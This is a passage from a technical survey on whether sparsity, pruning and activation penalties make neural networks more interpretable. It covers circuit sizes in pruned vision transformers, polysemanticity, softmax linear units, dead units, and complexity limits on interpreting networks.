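Tests of attribution maps need another control, which is to delete pixels in random order. A common test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a fast drop in the network's confidence counts as evidence of a good map. The pruned networks scored better on this test, but their confidence also dropped faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, and the map's advantage over the random order almost vanished at 90% sparsity. Pruned networks are more fragile in general. After Zhang ablated a random 10%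 of the nodes, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the network at 70% sparsity kept 50%, and the one at 90% kept 2%.

### Comparing circuits fairly

A class circuit in this study is a set of nodes that reproduces the network's yes-or-no decision about one class while every other node is held at its average value. Zhang trained a mask for each of 100 classes to select from 74,160 nodes. Training a mask can find a circuit that the full model does not use, as happened in language models on the nonsense task with "is" and "when", so Zhang took several precautions.

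The masks had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels, because masks trained on labels can produce rules that the network itself doesn't use. When Zhang relabelled the images of an unrelated class as the target class, training masks on these labels produced "circuits" in the dense network that followed this false rule with 92.9% accuracy.

Another precaution, the LayerNorm clamp, limits how much the rescaling step can amplify what remains after ablation. It divides by the size of the full network's signal or the circuit's, whichever is larger. In the earlier example, it divides by 10 instead of 0.4, so the part that favours the right answer becomes 0.02 instead of 0.5, and a few surviving nodes can no longer have the effect of many. The simpler rule of always dividing by the full network's size made training unstable and left some circuits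 with no nodes.

Because less accurate circuits can be smaller, Zhang compared circuits only at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a network predicts a class for 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never predicts that class agrees with the network on 90% of the images but has a κ of zero. This matters at 90% sparsity, where the network rarely predicts some classes. For each class, Zhang used the lowest κ that any network's circuit reached as the target, and trimmed the other circuits until they only just met it. The target averaged 0.69 across classes.

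With these precautions, pruning did not make the circuits smaller. They averaged 15.0% of the nodes in the dense network and 15.8% at both levels of sparsity. In a separate comparison with the control, finetuning alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits most, by 2.12 points over the dense network.

Pruning did not make the class circuits more separate either, even though it doubled or quadrupled the modularity of the weights. Nodes that appear in at least 90% of the circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit in the dense network, 18.4% at 70% sparsity and 19.7% at 90% sparsity.

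The evidence that pruning does not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. None of the alternative methods Zhang tried showed a clear decrease in circuit size, but some removed the increase. When Zhang set ablated nodes to their values on other images instead of their averages, circuits at 90% sparsity were about the same size as dense ones. Without the clamp, pruned circuits looked smaller, though the difference was within the margin of error.

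The pruned circuits look much smaller when we count weights instead of nodes. They had about a third as many weights as the dense circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They contained a slightly larger share of their network's remaining weights than the dense circuits did of theirs. Zhang prefers to count nodes because these are the units a reader has to interpret. By that measure, neither kind of network is close to readable, since 15% of 74,160 nodes is about 11,000. Stronger penalties on the mask gave equally faithful circuits with several thousand fewer nodes, but the reduction was similar for dense and pruned networks.

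### Restoring the missing weights

To check that circuits of these sizes contain what the network needs for each class, Zhang pruned the dense network to 70% sparsity without finetuning. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored a sample of the removed weights that were in that class's circuit. The restored weights made up only about 4% of the weights in the network's main layers.

Restoring the weights in a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, measured by the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. For American alligators, the class that Wanda damaged most, pruning cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

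Zhang also restored weights that five other methods had rated as important for the class. Restoring the weights chosen by the best of these methods undid 65% of the damage from Wanda, so the circuits contained information that simpler scores did not capture. This is good evidence that circuits from dense networks contain what each class depends on. The test did not cover circuits from pruned networks, although the size comparison relies on both kinds.

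The results come from two related vision transformers, both trained on labelled photographs. DeiT-B had circuits for only 20 classes. Zhang removed individual weights rather than whole nodes. The margins of error account for variation between classes but not between training runs.

### Why training and pruning might differ

Neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda takes into account which class a weight serves, so there was no particular reason to expect either to produce separate circuits. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Suppose a dense network uses 40 nodes together to detect dog snouts. Pruning can remove some of the edges between them, but the network still needs all 40. If the network were instead trained with few edges from the start, it might learn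 to detect snouts with two or three nodes.

Gao and colleagues found 16-fold smaller circuits in sparse-trained language models, and networks trained to be modular also had smaller circuits. Both results fit this account. Gao and colleagues also report that making the weights sparser made the activations sparser, which suggests that training had adapted the computation to the limit on weights. However, they measured circuit size by counting edges, and by a similar count Zhang's pruned circuits also became several times smaller, so some of the contrast between training and pruning may come from the choice of measure.

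The sparse factorisation by Yan and colleagues also produced smaller circuits, although it starts from a trained model. Zhang points out that it creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones. Circuit size may therefore depend on whether a method can change the units, not on whether it is applied during or after training.

Frankle and Bau's experiment partly tests the effect of training with sparse weights, because the weights that survived pruning went through most of training again with the sparse pattern in place. The number of interpretable units still did not rise. The test is only partial because the sparse pattern came from dense training, and because they measured single units rather than circuits. A direct test would train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and compare its circuits with those of the pruned one. Zhang proposes this experiment but has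 not run it.

### Saliency maps, concepts and objects

Other recent studies have reported benefits from pruning, mostly at low sparsity. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 in steps, up to 70% sparsity, using photographs from ten classes. Accuracy stayed near 84% throughout. They examined two kinds of saliency map, one based on plain gradients and one on integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. They also extracted "concepts", groups of image patches that activate the network in similar ways.

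Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers (Swin and ViT-B-32) almost completely. They measured how much of each map's highlighting fell on the object. They also tested whether a program could use the networks' internal features to locate objects without labels, and how well the networks recognised distorted images that people find easy.

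| Study | Measure | Sparsity that helped | Sparsity that harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suwal and colleagues | Focus of saliency maps | Best at 10% (plain) and 20% (integrated) | Maps look noisier again from 50% |
| Suwal and colleagues | Faithfulness of plain gradients | Most levels, best at 20% | None |
| Suwal and colleagues | Faithfulness of integrated gradients | Above 30%, best at 50–70% | Little change up to 20% |
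| Suwal and colleagues | Coherence of concepts | Little change at 10–20% | 30% and above |
| Cassano and colleagues | Highlighting on the object | 15% (ResNet18), 25.8% (ResNet50), partly at 50% (Swin) | Rising levels in ViT-B-32, with integrated gradients |
| Cassano and colleagues | Locating objects | 85% (ResNet18); 40%, 60% and 90% (ViT-B-32) | Above 95% (ViT-B-32) |
| Cassano and colleagues | Recognising distorted images | A few levels (ResNet18) | Most levels, especially in larger networks |

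No level of sparsity is best for everything, even within one network. In ResNet-18, integrated gradients were most faithful at 50–70% sparsity, where the concepts were already badly mixed. In the unpruned network, the main concepts for the parachute class were bright canopies against a clear sky. By 70% sparsity, most of them included unrelated textures, text or buildings. An attribution map might correctly mark the pixels that matter while the network combines them into something people would not recognise. The evidence about concepts is thin because it comes from looking at the patches for this one class.

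Some of the gains may not be real improvements in interpretability. Suwal and colleagues judged faithfulness by how quickly accuracy fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels, but accuracy or confidence can also fall faster because pruning has made a network fragile, as Zhang's random deletions showed. Both studies also compared pruned, retrained networks with the original, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. Isolated peaks, such as those at 40%, 60% and 90% in ViT-B-32, could easily be chance results when researchers test many pruning levels.

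### Sparse-autoencoder features after pruning

Someone who has trained a sparse autoencoder on a dense language model may want to keep using it after pruning the model. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) proved an upper limit on how much worse the autoencoder can become at reconstructing the model's activations. For a given autoencoder, the limit depends on the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output. In the example with h₂, magnitude pruning changes the total by about 6, or 36 when squared, while Wanda changes it by about 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. SparseGPT, a third method, also accounts for correlations between inputs.

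In tests on four models without any retraining, no level of sparsity helped consistently. In Gemma 2 2B, the damage grew as sparsity rose from 25% to 40% to 50%, and was worst in the middle layers. Magnitude pruning did the most harm, but most of it did not show in a general reconstruction score, which fell only from 0.99 to 0.96 in the middle layers at 50% sparsity. Another test deletes the features for one concept and checks whether the model loses only that concept. Here the score fell from 0.042 to 0.009 with magnitude pruning and to 0.030 with Wanda. An autoencoder can therefore seem to work on a pruned model when it is no longer useful for experiments.

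Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) were more optimistic about reusing autoencoders in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. In Gemma 3 1B, an existing autoencoder left 1.1% of the variation in the dense model's activations unexplained, and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. But the pruned model, like the GoogLeNet that could only guess, kept a good interpretability score even though it could hardly predict text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, had risen from 64 to about 34,000.

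Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction as before. In Gemma 3, 84% of the features survived Wanda at 20% sparsity, 67% at 30% and 17% at 60%. Magnitude pruning preserved 73%, 52% and 1% at the same sparsities. Wanda preserved more features even at 30%, where it damaged this model's predictions more than magnitude pruning did.

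Rarely active features survived much more often than frequently active ones (76% against 15% in Gemma 3 after magnitude pruning at 30%). Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves specialised information and destroys generic features. The autoencoders' random starts may be a simpler explanation. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features, so the start strongly affects which features an autoencoder learns. If the autoencoders for the dense and pruned models shared a random start, rarely active features could match because training had hardly changed them.

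How well a feature survived pruning was also a poor guide to its importance. Deleting single features with the closest matches after pruning affected the model's output about as much as deleting those with the weakest matches, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

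## Penalties and the meaning of single units

When Frankle and Bau pruned a trained network, the number of interpretable units hardly changed until most of the weights were gone. A penalty applied throughout training can have a larger effect, because it helps to determine which features each unit represents. It can also make units harder to interpret. If a network has fewer units than useful features, or if the objective penalises each unit used, the objective may be lowest when two features share a unit.

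### When sharing is cheaper

Suppose a network must store two features, A and B, in a single hidden unit and reproduce both. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network could use the unit for A alone and always output 0 for B. Its squared error is then 1 whenever B is present and 0 otherwise, so it averages p.

The unit could also store A − B. A positive value means A, a negative value means B, and a ReLU on each output separates the two. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are wrong. The average squared error is 2p², where p is the probability that each feature is present. If p is 0.1, the error is 0.1 with a dedicated unit and 0.02 with a shared one. Sharing has the lower error whenever each feature is present less than half the time, but it gives the unit two unrelated meanings.

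Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a version of this problem, varying how often the features occurred and how heavily errors on B counted. Depending on these settings, the networks ignored B, stored both features in the unit, or used the unit for B alone, with abrupt changes between these solutions. Without the ReLU, sharing the unit would have no advantage, because A on its own would produce an output of −1 for B.

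With a second hidden unit, the network can give A and B one unit each, and the error falls to zero. The shared unit has incoming weights of 1 and −1, while the separate units have one incoming weight of 1 each. The sum of squares and the sum of absolute weights are both 2 in either case, so L2 and L1 penalties don't favour either solution. But the group lasso penalty is 1.41λ for the shared unit and 2λ for the separate ones. With these weights and p = 0.1, sharing reduces the penalty by 0.59λ and adds an error of 0.02, so it gives a lower sum of error and penalty once λ exceeds 0.034. At p = 0.01, this threshold is only 0.00034.

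Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, generalise this trade-off. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ lists the feature's weights into the hidden units. In the shared unit, A and B each have a capacity of ½. The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of units. At the best solution, features share only if a little more capacity would be equally valuable to each of them. If capacity became more valuable the more of it a feature had, every feature would get a whole dimension or none.

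They solved the problem exactly for a network that adds up the squares of its features, each multiplied by an importance v. A feature shares when

2t/(k − 1) < v < t

where t depends on the number of units and k measures how much of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. More important features get a dimension of their own, and less important ones disappear. Consider a feature that is absent 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative by a fixed amount. Its k is 10, so it shares if its importance is between 0.22t and t. If it is absent 99% of the time, k is 100 and the range starts at 0.02t. With k at 3 or below, features never share.

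Removing units raises t, so some features that had their own dimension begin to share one, and others are no longer represented. A node penalty that removes units the features needed can therefore make the remaining units harder to interpret. Both analyses use artificial, independent features, so they do not show how often this happens in real networks.

### Sharing by chance

A unit can also end up with two meanings even when the network has enough units for every feature and sharing them has no advantage. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random initial weights.

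Their main example is a network that has to reproduce n features using m hidden units, where m is at least n. Each input is a single feature with value 1, and an L1 penalty applies to the hidden units' activations. With these inputs, the activations equal that feature's weights, so this is also an L1 penalty on the edges.

At first, every feature has small random weights into all the units. Apart from constant factors, and ignoring interference between features, each training step changes a positive weight w in proportion to

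(1 − L) × w − λ

where L is the sum of that feature's squared weights. The first term comes from the prediction loss and helps large weights most. The second comes from the penalty and is the same for every weight. Suppose L is 0.9 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As L approaches 1, the break-even size, λ/(1 − L), rises and larger and larger weights start to shrink, until the feature has only one left. The unit that happened to start with the largest weight usually wins.

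The same unit may start with the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both weights soon fall to zero. If the signs are opposite, the unit can be positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes, just as it stored A − B above. The prediction loss and the L1 penalty are then as low as with two separate units, so the training objective does not favour separating the features.

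Two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest unit, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. With about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of shared units is

n² / (4m)

For 256 features, this formula gives 64 shared units in a network of 256 units and 4 in a network of 4,096. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of these sizes and several in between, the number of shared units closely matched the formula. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 units, so adding units is an inefficient way to prevent sharing. The researchers suggest duplicating a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then keep one feature, but they did not test this.

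Removing the penalty would not necessarily make the network clearer. In a discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, an early report of this work, the researchers explain that without the L1 penalty every hidden unit would have nonzero weights for every feature. With the penalty, most of the units in use have a single meaning and a minority have two.

A reader in the same discussion predicted that much of the sharing would disappear if features sometimes occurred together, since opposite signs would then cause errors. The researchers agreed this was worth testing, but thought most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The 2024 paper gives noise in the units as another cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Lecomte and colleagues also observed the mechanism in trained models. It points out that finding a unit with several meanings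 does not reveal whether the network had too few units for its features or an unlucky initialisation.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Features may also fail to line up with units because nothing in training rewards alignment. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. The rotation replaced each unit's activation with a mixture of all of them, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The network's outputs stay exactly the same if the next layer undoes the rotation. Therefore, neither accuracy nor an L2 penalty that rotation leaves unchanged can show whether single units are readable.

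Bau and colleagues used the labelled-image method that Frankle and Bau later applied to pruned networks, but with a slightly lower threshold for a match. They compared the ordinary network with one trained without dropout and one trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread.

The network without dropout had more units that detected textures and fewer that detected objects than the network with dropout, and its accuracy was 49.2% compared with 50.0%. Dropout may therefore encourage units that detect objects. However, it acted only on the layers after the one Bau and colleagues measured, so any effect on these units was indirect.

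Batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. Three repeats of ordinary training from different random weights gave similar numbers of interpretable units, so the starting weights are unlikely to explain the drop. Bau and colleagues suspect that evening out the units' scales makes it easier for training to rotate the representation, but they did not test this.

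They also tripled the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it. The network then detected many more concepts, with accuracy only half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts. This fits the idea that features share units when units are scarce, though Casper and colleagues' comparison of wide and thin networks, which used a different measure, found slight evidence against it.

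### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to align features with neurons by changing the activation function of a language model's MLP layers. They used

x × softmax(x)

where softmax converts a layer's activations into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest activations getting most of the total. For example:

- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0).
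- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

A feature that activates one neuron strongly keeps its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore favour features that each have a dedicated neuron.

Models that used the new function alone predicted only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after the function removed this disadvantage.

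To test readability, the researchers looked at passages of text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five of each kind. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the usual activation function scored about halfway between the two kinds, so the new function did not account for the whole gain.

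The readable neurons included one for numbers that count people, and three for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding early-layer neurons in ordinary models, but they understood many in the new models.

But the normalisation step that restored performance may also have hidden other features. When no neuron is strongly active, its rescaling can enlarge the small, spread-out activations that the new function had reduced. Later layers can then use features that are barely visible in the activations researchers inspect. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words. The check was informal and not blind, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

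*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a similar mixture in small artificial networks. Some neurons each represented one feature, while a group of polysemantic neurons together passed on an approximate copy of the input. A network can therefore have a high share of neurons that each represent one feature and still do a lot of computation that nobody has explained.

Elhage and colleagues still considered the softmax linear unit an improvement, because they could understand more features than before. But they later became more pessimistic about their measure, after further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations usually has one meaning overall, especially when researchers design a model to make the strongest activations clear.

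### Sparse activity without single meanings

Some of the same researchers later took activation sparsity to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of neurons, but many neurons still had several meanings.

They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so the neuron with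 two meanings gives better predictions.

This argument applies to cross-entropy, the loss function that language models normally use. With squared error, the two solutions may be equally good, or the one with a single meaning may be better. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, but partial improvement is still possible. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed only eight active neurons per layer, the neurons became much easier to describe.

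A sparse autoencoder uses squared error, but its sparsity limit can create mixed units in another way. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces the mixing to features that frequently occur together. If two features point in perpendicular directions and are both present with strength 1, two separate units need a total activation of 2 to represent them, while one unit pointing halfway between the features reproduces both with an activation of 1.41. An L1 penalty on activations therefore favours the mixed unit if the features nearly always appear together. In the toy networks above, by contrast, sharing a unit reduced the loss when features rarely occurred together.

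### Dead units

A penalty on activations can also make units permanently inactive, or "dead". If a ReLU unit's total input is negative for every example, its output and slope are always zero, so training on the prediction loss cannot reactivate it.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report that up to 90.6% of neurons died under an L1 penalty, while a score for the quality of the whole representation stayed roughly stable. They describe this as a collapse of interpretability intrinsic to sparsification, but their architecture does not support such a general conclusion.

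The main network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into ten numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. Roy and colleagues attached sparse autoencoders to it, the larger of which has 8,192 features. The "neurons" that died were some of these features, not units of the main network. The stable score, the mutual information gap, measures whether each property of the picture, such as an object's size, depends mainly on one of the ten numbers. Since the two measures concern different parts of the model, one can easily change without the other.

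They trained on two sets of artificial pictures and compared L1 with a top-k limit, which keeps only the k largest activations. They lowered k from 500 to 50 during training. An entry counted as dead if it was active less than 0.1% of the time, and as specialised if it carried enough information about at least one property. These are the results for Shapes3D, the more complex of the two sets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

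| Setting | Dead entries | Specialised entries | Specialised share of living entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 500 | 4.8% | 905 | 11.6% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 10.7% |
| L1 | 90.6% | 86 | 11.2% |

The number of specialised entries fell sharply, but their share of the active entries barely changed. A reader would therefore have far fewer entries to study, with about the same proportion specialised. Something was lost if the 86 remaining entries no longer covered all six properties of the pictures, but these counts do not show whether they did. The reconstructions were about equally accurate with both methods.

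The comparison between L1 and top-k is also uneven, because L1 left far fewer entries active. In the L1 run that Roy and colleagues plotted for Shapes3D, about 90% of entries were dead from the start, so the gradual increase in the penalty can't have killed most of them. The mutual information gap was stable but low, with averages between 0.14 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ten numbers never separated the properties well. For L1 on the simpler pictures, the variation between three runs was larger than the average.

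The dead entries were hard to revive. Roy and colleagues reset inactive entries during training, and then trained the top-k models for another 100 passes through the data. The share of dead entries did not fall on the simpler pictures, and fell only to 59.8% on Shapes3D. Anyone who uses an activation penalty should therefore check for dead units early.

### What would count as a real gain

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful breakdown of a layer into features, which can also be applied to single units. People should be able to describe when a unit is active across varied data. The unit's effects on later layers should match that description. The units people understand should together account for a large part of what the layer does.

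Meeting the first condition requires examining weak activations as well as strong ones, and accounting for words that have several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs only share a word. For instance, a neuron that detects the word "bank" might appear to represent both rivers and finance.

Ablation can test the second condition if researchers look at the right outputs. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a scene classifier and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. One would expect these classes to be affected given the unit's label, but a researcher who checked only overall accuracy might have concluded that the unit hardly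 mattered.

For the third condition, researchers could keep only the units they understand, hold the rest at their average values and measure how much worse the predictions become. This would show whether important features remained in units nobody could read, which is the main doubt about the softmax linear unit. They would need to compare networks with and without the penalty at equal accuracy, and count the concepts the readable units cover as well as the share of units that are readable. If 35 of 100 units are readable and a penalty disables 50 of the others, the readable share of the remaining units doubles to 70%, but people can read only the same 35 units as before.

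## Why there is no general guarantee

A guarantee has to cover tasks and networks that nobody has tested, so experiments can refute one but cannot establish it. Written out in full, it would be a statement of this kind:

for every task and dataset, and any two equally accurate networks A and B,

if penalty(A) < penalty(B), then A scores at least as well as B on the yardstick

The measure of interpretability could be average path length, circuit size or anything else, as long as it is chosen in advance. The equal-accuracy condition excludes networks that a very strong penalty has made simple but useless.

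Wu and colleagues did not write out a statement like this, but one counterexample to a guarantee is enough to confirm their remark for a given penalty and measure of interpretability.

### What the weights leave out

A penalty depends only on the weights, but how well a person understands a network also depends on what its nodes represent and what that person already knows.

Suppose a hospital's data includes each patient's age, blood pressure and a number labelled "score 17", which comes from undocumented old software. The doctors don't know that score 17 is age plus blood pressure. Network A predicts risk from score 17 alone, through one edge of weight 1. Network B uses age and blood pressure, each through an edge of weight 1. The two networks always give the same output. The L0, L1 and L2 penalties are all 1 for A and 2 for B, but a doctor can compare only B with medical knowledge.

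If someone then finds the documentation for score 17, A becomes at least as easy to understand as B, although no weight has changed. A penalty could be larger for undocumented inputs, but a person would first have to list them. The list would also depend on the reader, just as the small network for adding velocities is easier to understand for a physicist who knows about rapidity.

### The parity of 20 bits

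The yardsticks themselves can also disagree. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For two bits, parity is the same as exclusive or (XOR), and a small ReLU network can compute it:

XOR(a, b) = relu(a + b) − 2 × relu(a + b − 1)

The network outputs 1 − 0 = 1 if only one bit is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are. It has six edges, four into its two hidden nodes and two out of them. A chain of 19 such networks, each combining the answer so far with the next bit, computes the parity of 20 bits with 114 edges.

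A decision tree for the same task has 2²⁰ leaves, or 1,048,576, because changing any one bit changes the parity, so every branch must test all 20 bits. Each prediction still takes only 20 tests. By the standard that Wu and colleagues used in 2018, which allowed path lengths up to 25, a person could work through this tree by hand.

The size also depends on whether separate branches can rejoin. They can in decision diagrams, which *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies alongside trees. A decision diagram for parity only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it needs one test for the first bit and two for each later bit.

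| Description of parity | 20 bits | 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the chain of XOR networks | 114 | 234 |
| Tests per prediction in a decision tree | 20 | 40 |
| Leaves in the decision tree | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |
| Tests in a decision diagram | 39 | 79 |
| In English | "Is the number of ones odd?" | "Is the number of ones odd?" |

The gaps between these measures grow without limit as the number of bits increases, so even a proven guarantee about edges or path length would not carry over to the size of the tree. Parity also shows that a readable function need not be smooth. Few functions of 20 bits are easier to describe, but none is less smooth, since changing any one bit flips the answer.

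Another network has a lower penalty than the XOR chain. It adds up the 20 bits in a single node and then "folds" the total. A fold at 16 replaces any total above 16 with 32 minus that total, which keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even. Further folds at 8, 4, 2 and 1 leave only the parity. A fold at c is relu(z) − 2 × relu(z − c), which takes four edges, so the whole network has 20 + 5 × 4 = 40 edges.

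This network has a lower penalty than the chain under L0, L1, L2 and the group lasso. Its L1 penalty, for example, is 45 instead of 133. Its circuit is also smaller, and its path length is the same because it computes the same function. But most people would probably understand the chain sooner. Each intermediate answer in the chain has an obvious meaning, the parity of the bits so far, whereas after two folds this network holds some number between 0 and 8 that happens to have the right parity.

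### A sparse network that nobody can run backwards

One might still hope that a network is readable if each node has only a few edges. Boolean circuits show otherwise. NIST, the US standards agency, defines these as graphs in which wires carry bits between simple logic gates. Barceló and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can imitate any such circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, two of the gates are

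NOT a = relu(1 − a)

a AND b = relu(a + b − 1)

The XOR network above provides a third gate. Any circuit made of these gates is therefore a network in which no node has more than two incoming edges.

One such circuit computes SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function. The function turns a message into a short string of bits, and cryptographers designed it so that finding a message that produces a given string is infeasible. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, an online collection by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, includes a circuit for one round of hashing, which mixes a block of the message into the result so far. This circuit has 22,573 AND gates, 110,644 XOR gates and 1,856 NOT gates.

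If connections may skip layers, the network has 710,866 edges, counting two for each AND, six for each XOR and one for each NOT. That is about as many as 174 neurons would have in a dense version of the transformers that Gao and colleagues trained. Every weight is 1, −1 or −2, and every gate's function is easy to understand.

Whether this network is interpretable depends on the standard used. Someone with the published description of SHA-256 can follow every step and explain its purpose, but nobody can tell from the network which inputs would produce a given output. Someone with only the graph would first have to discover that it computes a hash function.

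The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle much like this. As *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes, the firm published a hand-designed network with all its weights, unsure whether anyone could solve it. The network's output was zero for almost every input, and solvers had to find an input that made it positive. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), the network had 55 inputs, 2,721 linear layers and whole-number weights. It turned out to compute a slightly faulty version of MD5, an older hash function. People worked this out, but at least one solver still had to try candidate inputs until one fitted.

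People designed both of these networks, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a hash function. The networks show that having few edges per node is not enough to make a network readable, but they are poor evidence about what a typical sparse network looks like after training.

### Questions that are hard even for a computer

A reader who cannot follow a network by eye might use a computer to answer questions about it. Barceló and colleagues studied how long this takes in the worst case, for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For example, if a journal used such a model to accept or reject papers, someone whose paper was rejected might want to know the fewest changes that would get it accepted, or the smallest set of facts about the paper that guaranteed its rejection.

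| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the answer, whatever the rest are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Are there k inputs that settle the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If these inputs stay fixed, how many combinations of the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

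"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels refer to classes of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even if we could solve NP-complete ones instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions rather than finding one.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. They don't show which of the two is easier to interpret, because a linear model makes it easy to find the smallest sufficient set of inputs and a tree makes it easy to count combinations.

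Finding the fewest input changes that would alter a network's answer is hard because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. In a linear model, each input supports or opposes the current answer by a fixed amount, so a computer can rank the inputs and change the strongest supporters first. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for networks by turning vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a network.

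A simple version of their construction uses a museum whose corridors connect at junctions. Each input is 1 if a particular junction has a guard and 0 if not. For a corridor between junctions u and v, one hidden node computes relu(1 − u − v), which is 1 only if neither end has a guard. The output is "yes" if every hidden node is zero. If the museum starts with no guards, the smallest number of input changes that produces a "yes" is the smallest number of guards who can watch every corridor. Finding that number is the vertex cover problem.

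This network has one hidden layer, two incoming edges per hidden node and a weight of −1 on every edge. Each hidden node has a single clear meaning, "this corridor is unguarded". The network does well by most standards a penalty could aim for, yet nobody knows a fast way to answer the question for every museum.

Small circuits are also hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed. Answering this is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work for all possible inputs. Approximation does not avoid the problem, because the paper also proves, under standard assumptions, that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of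 the smallest circuit.

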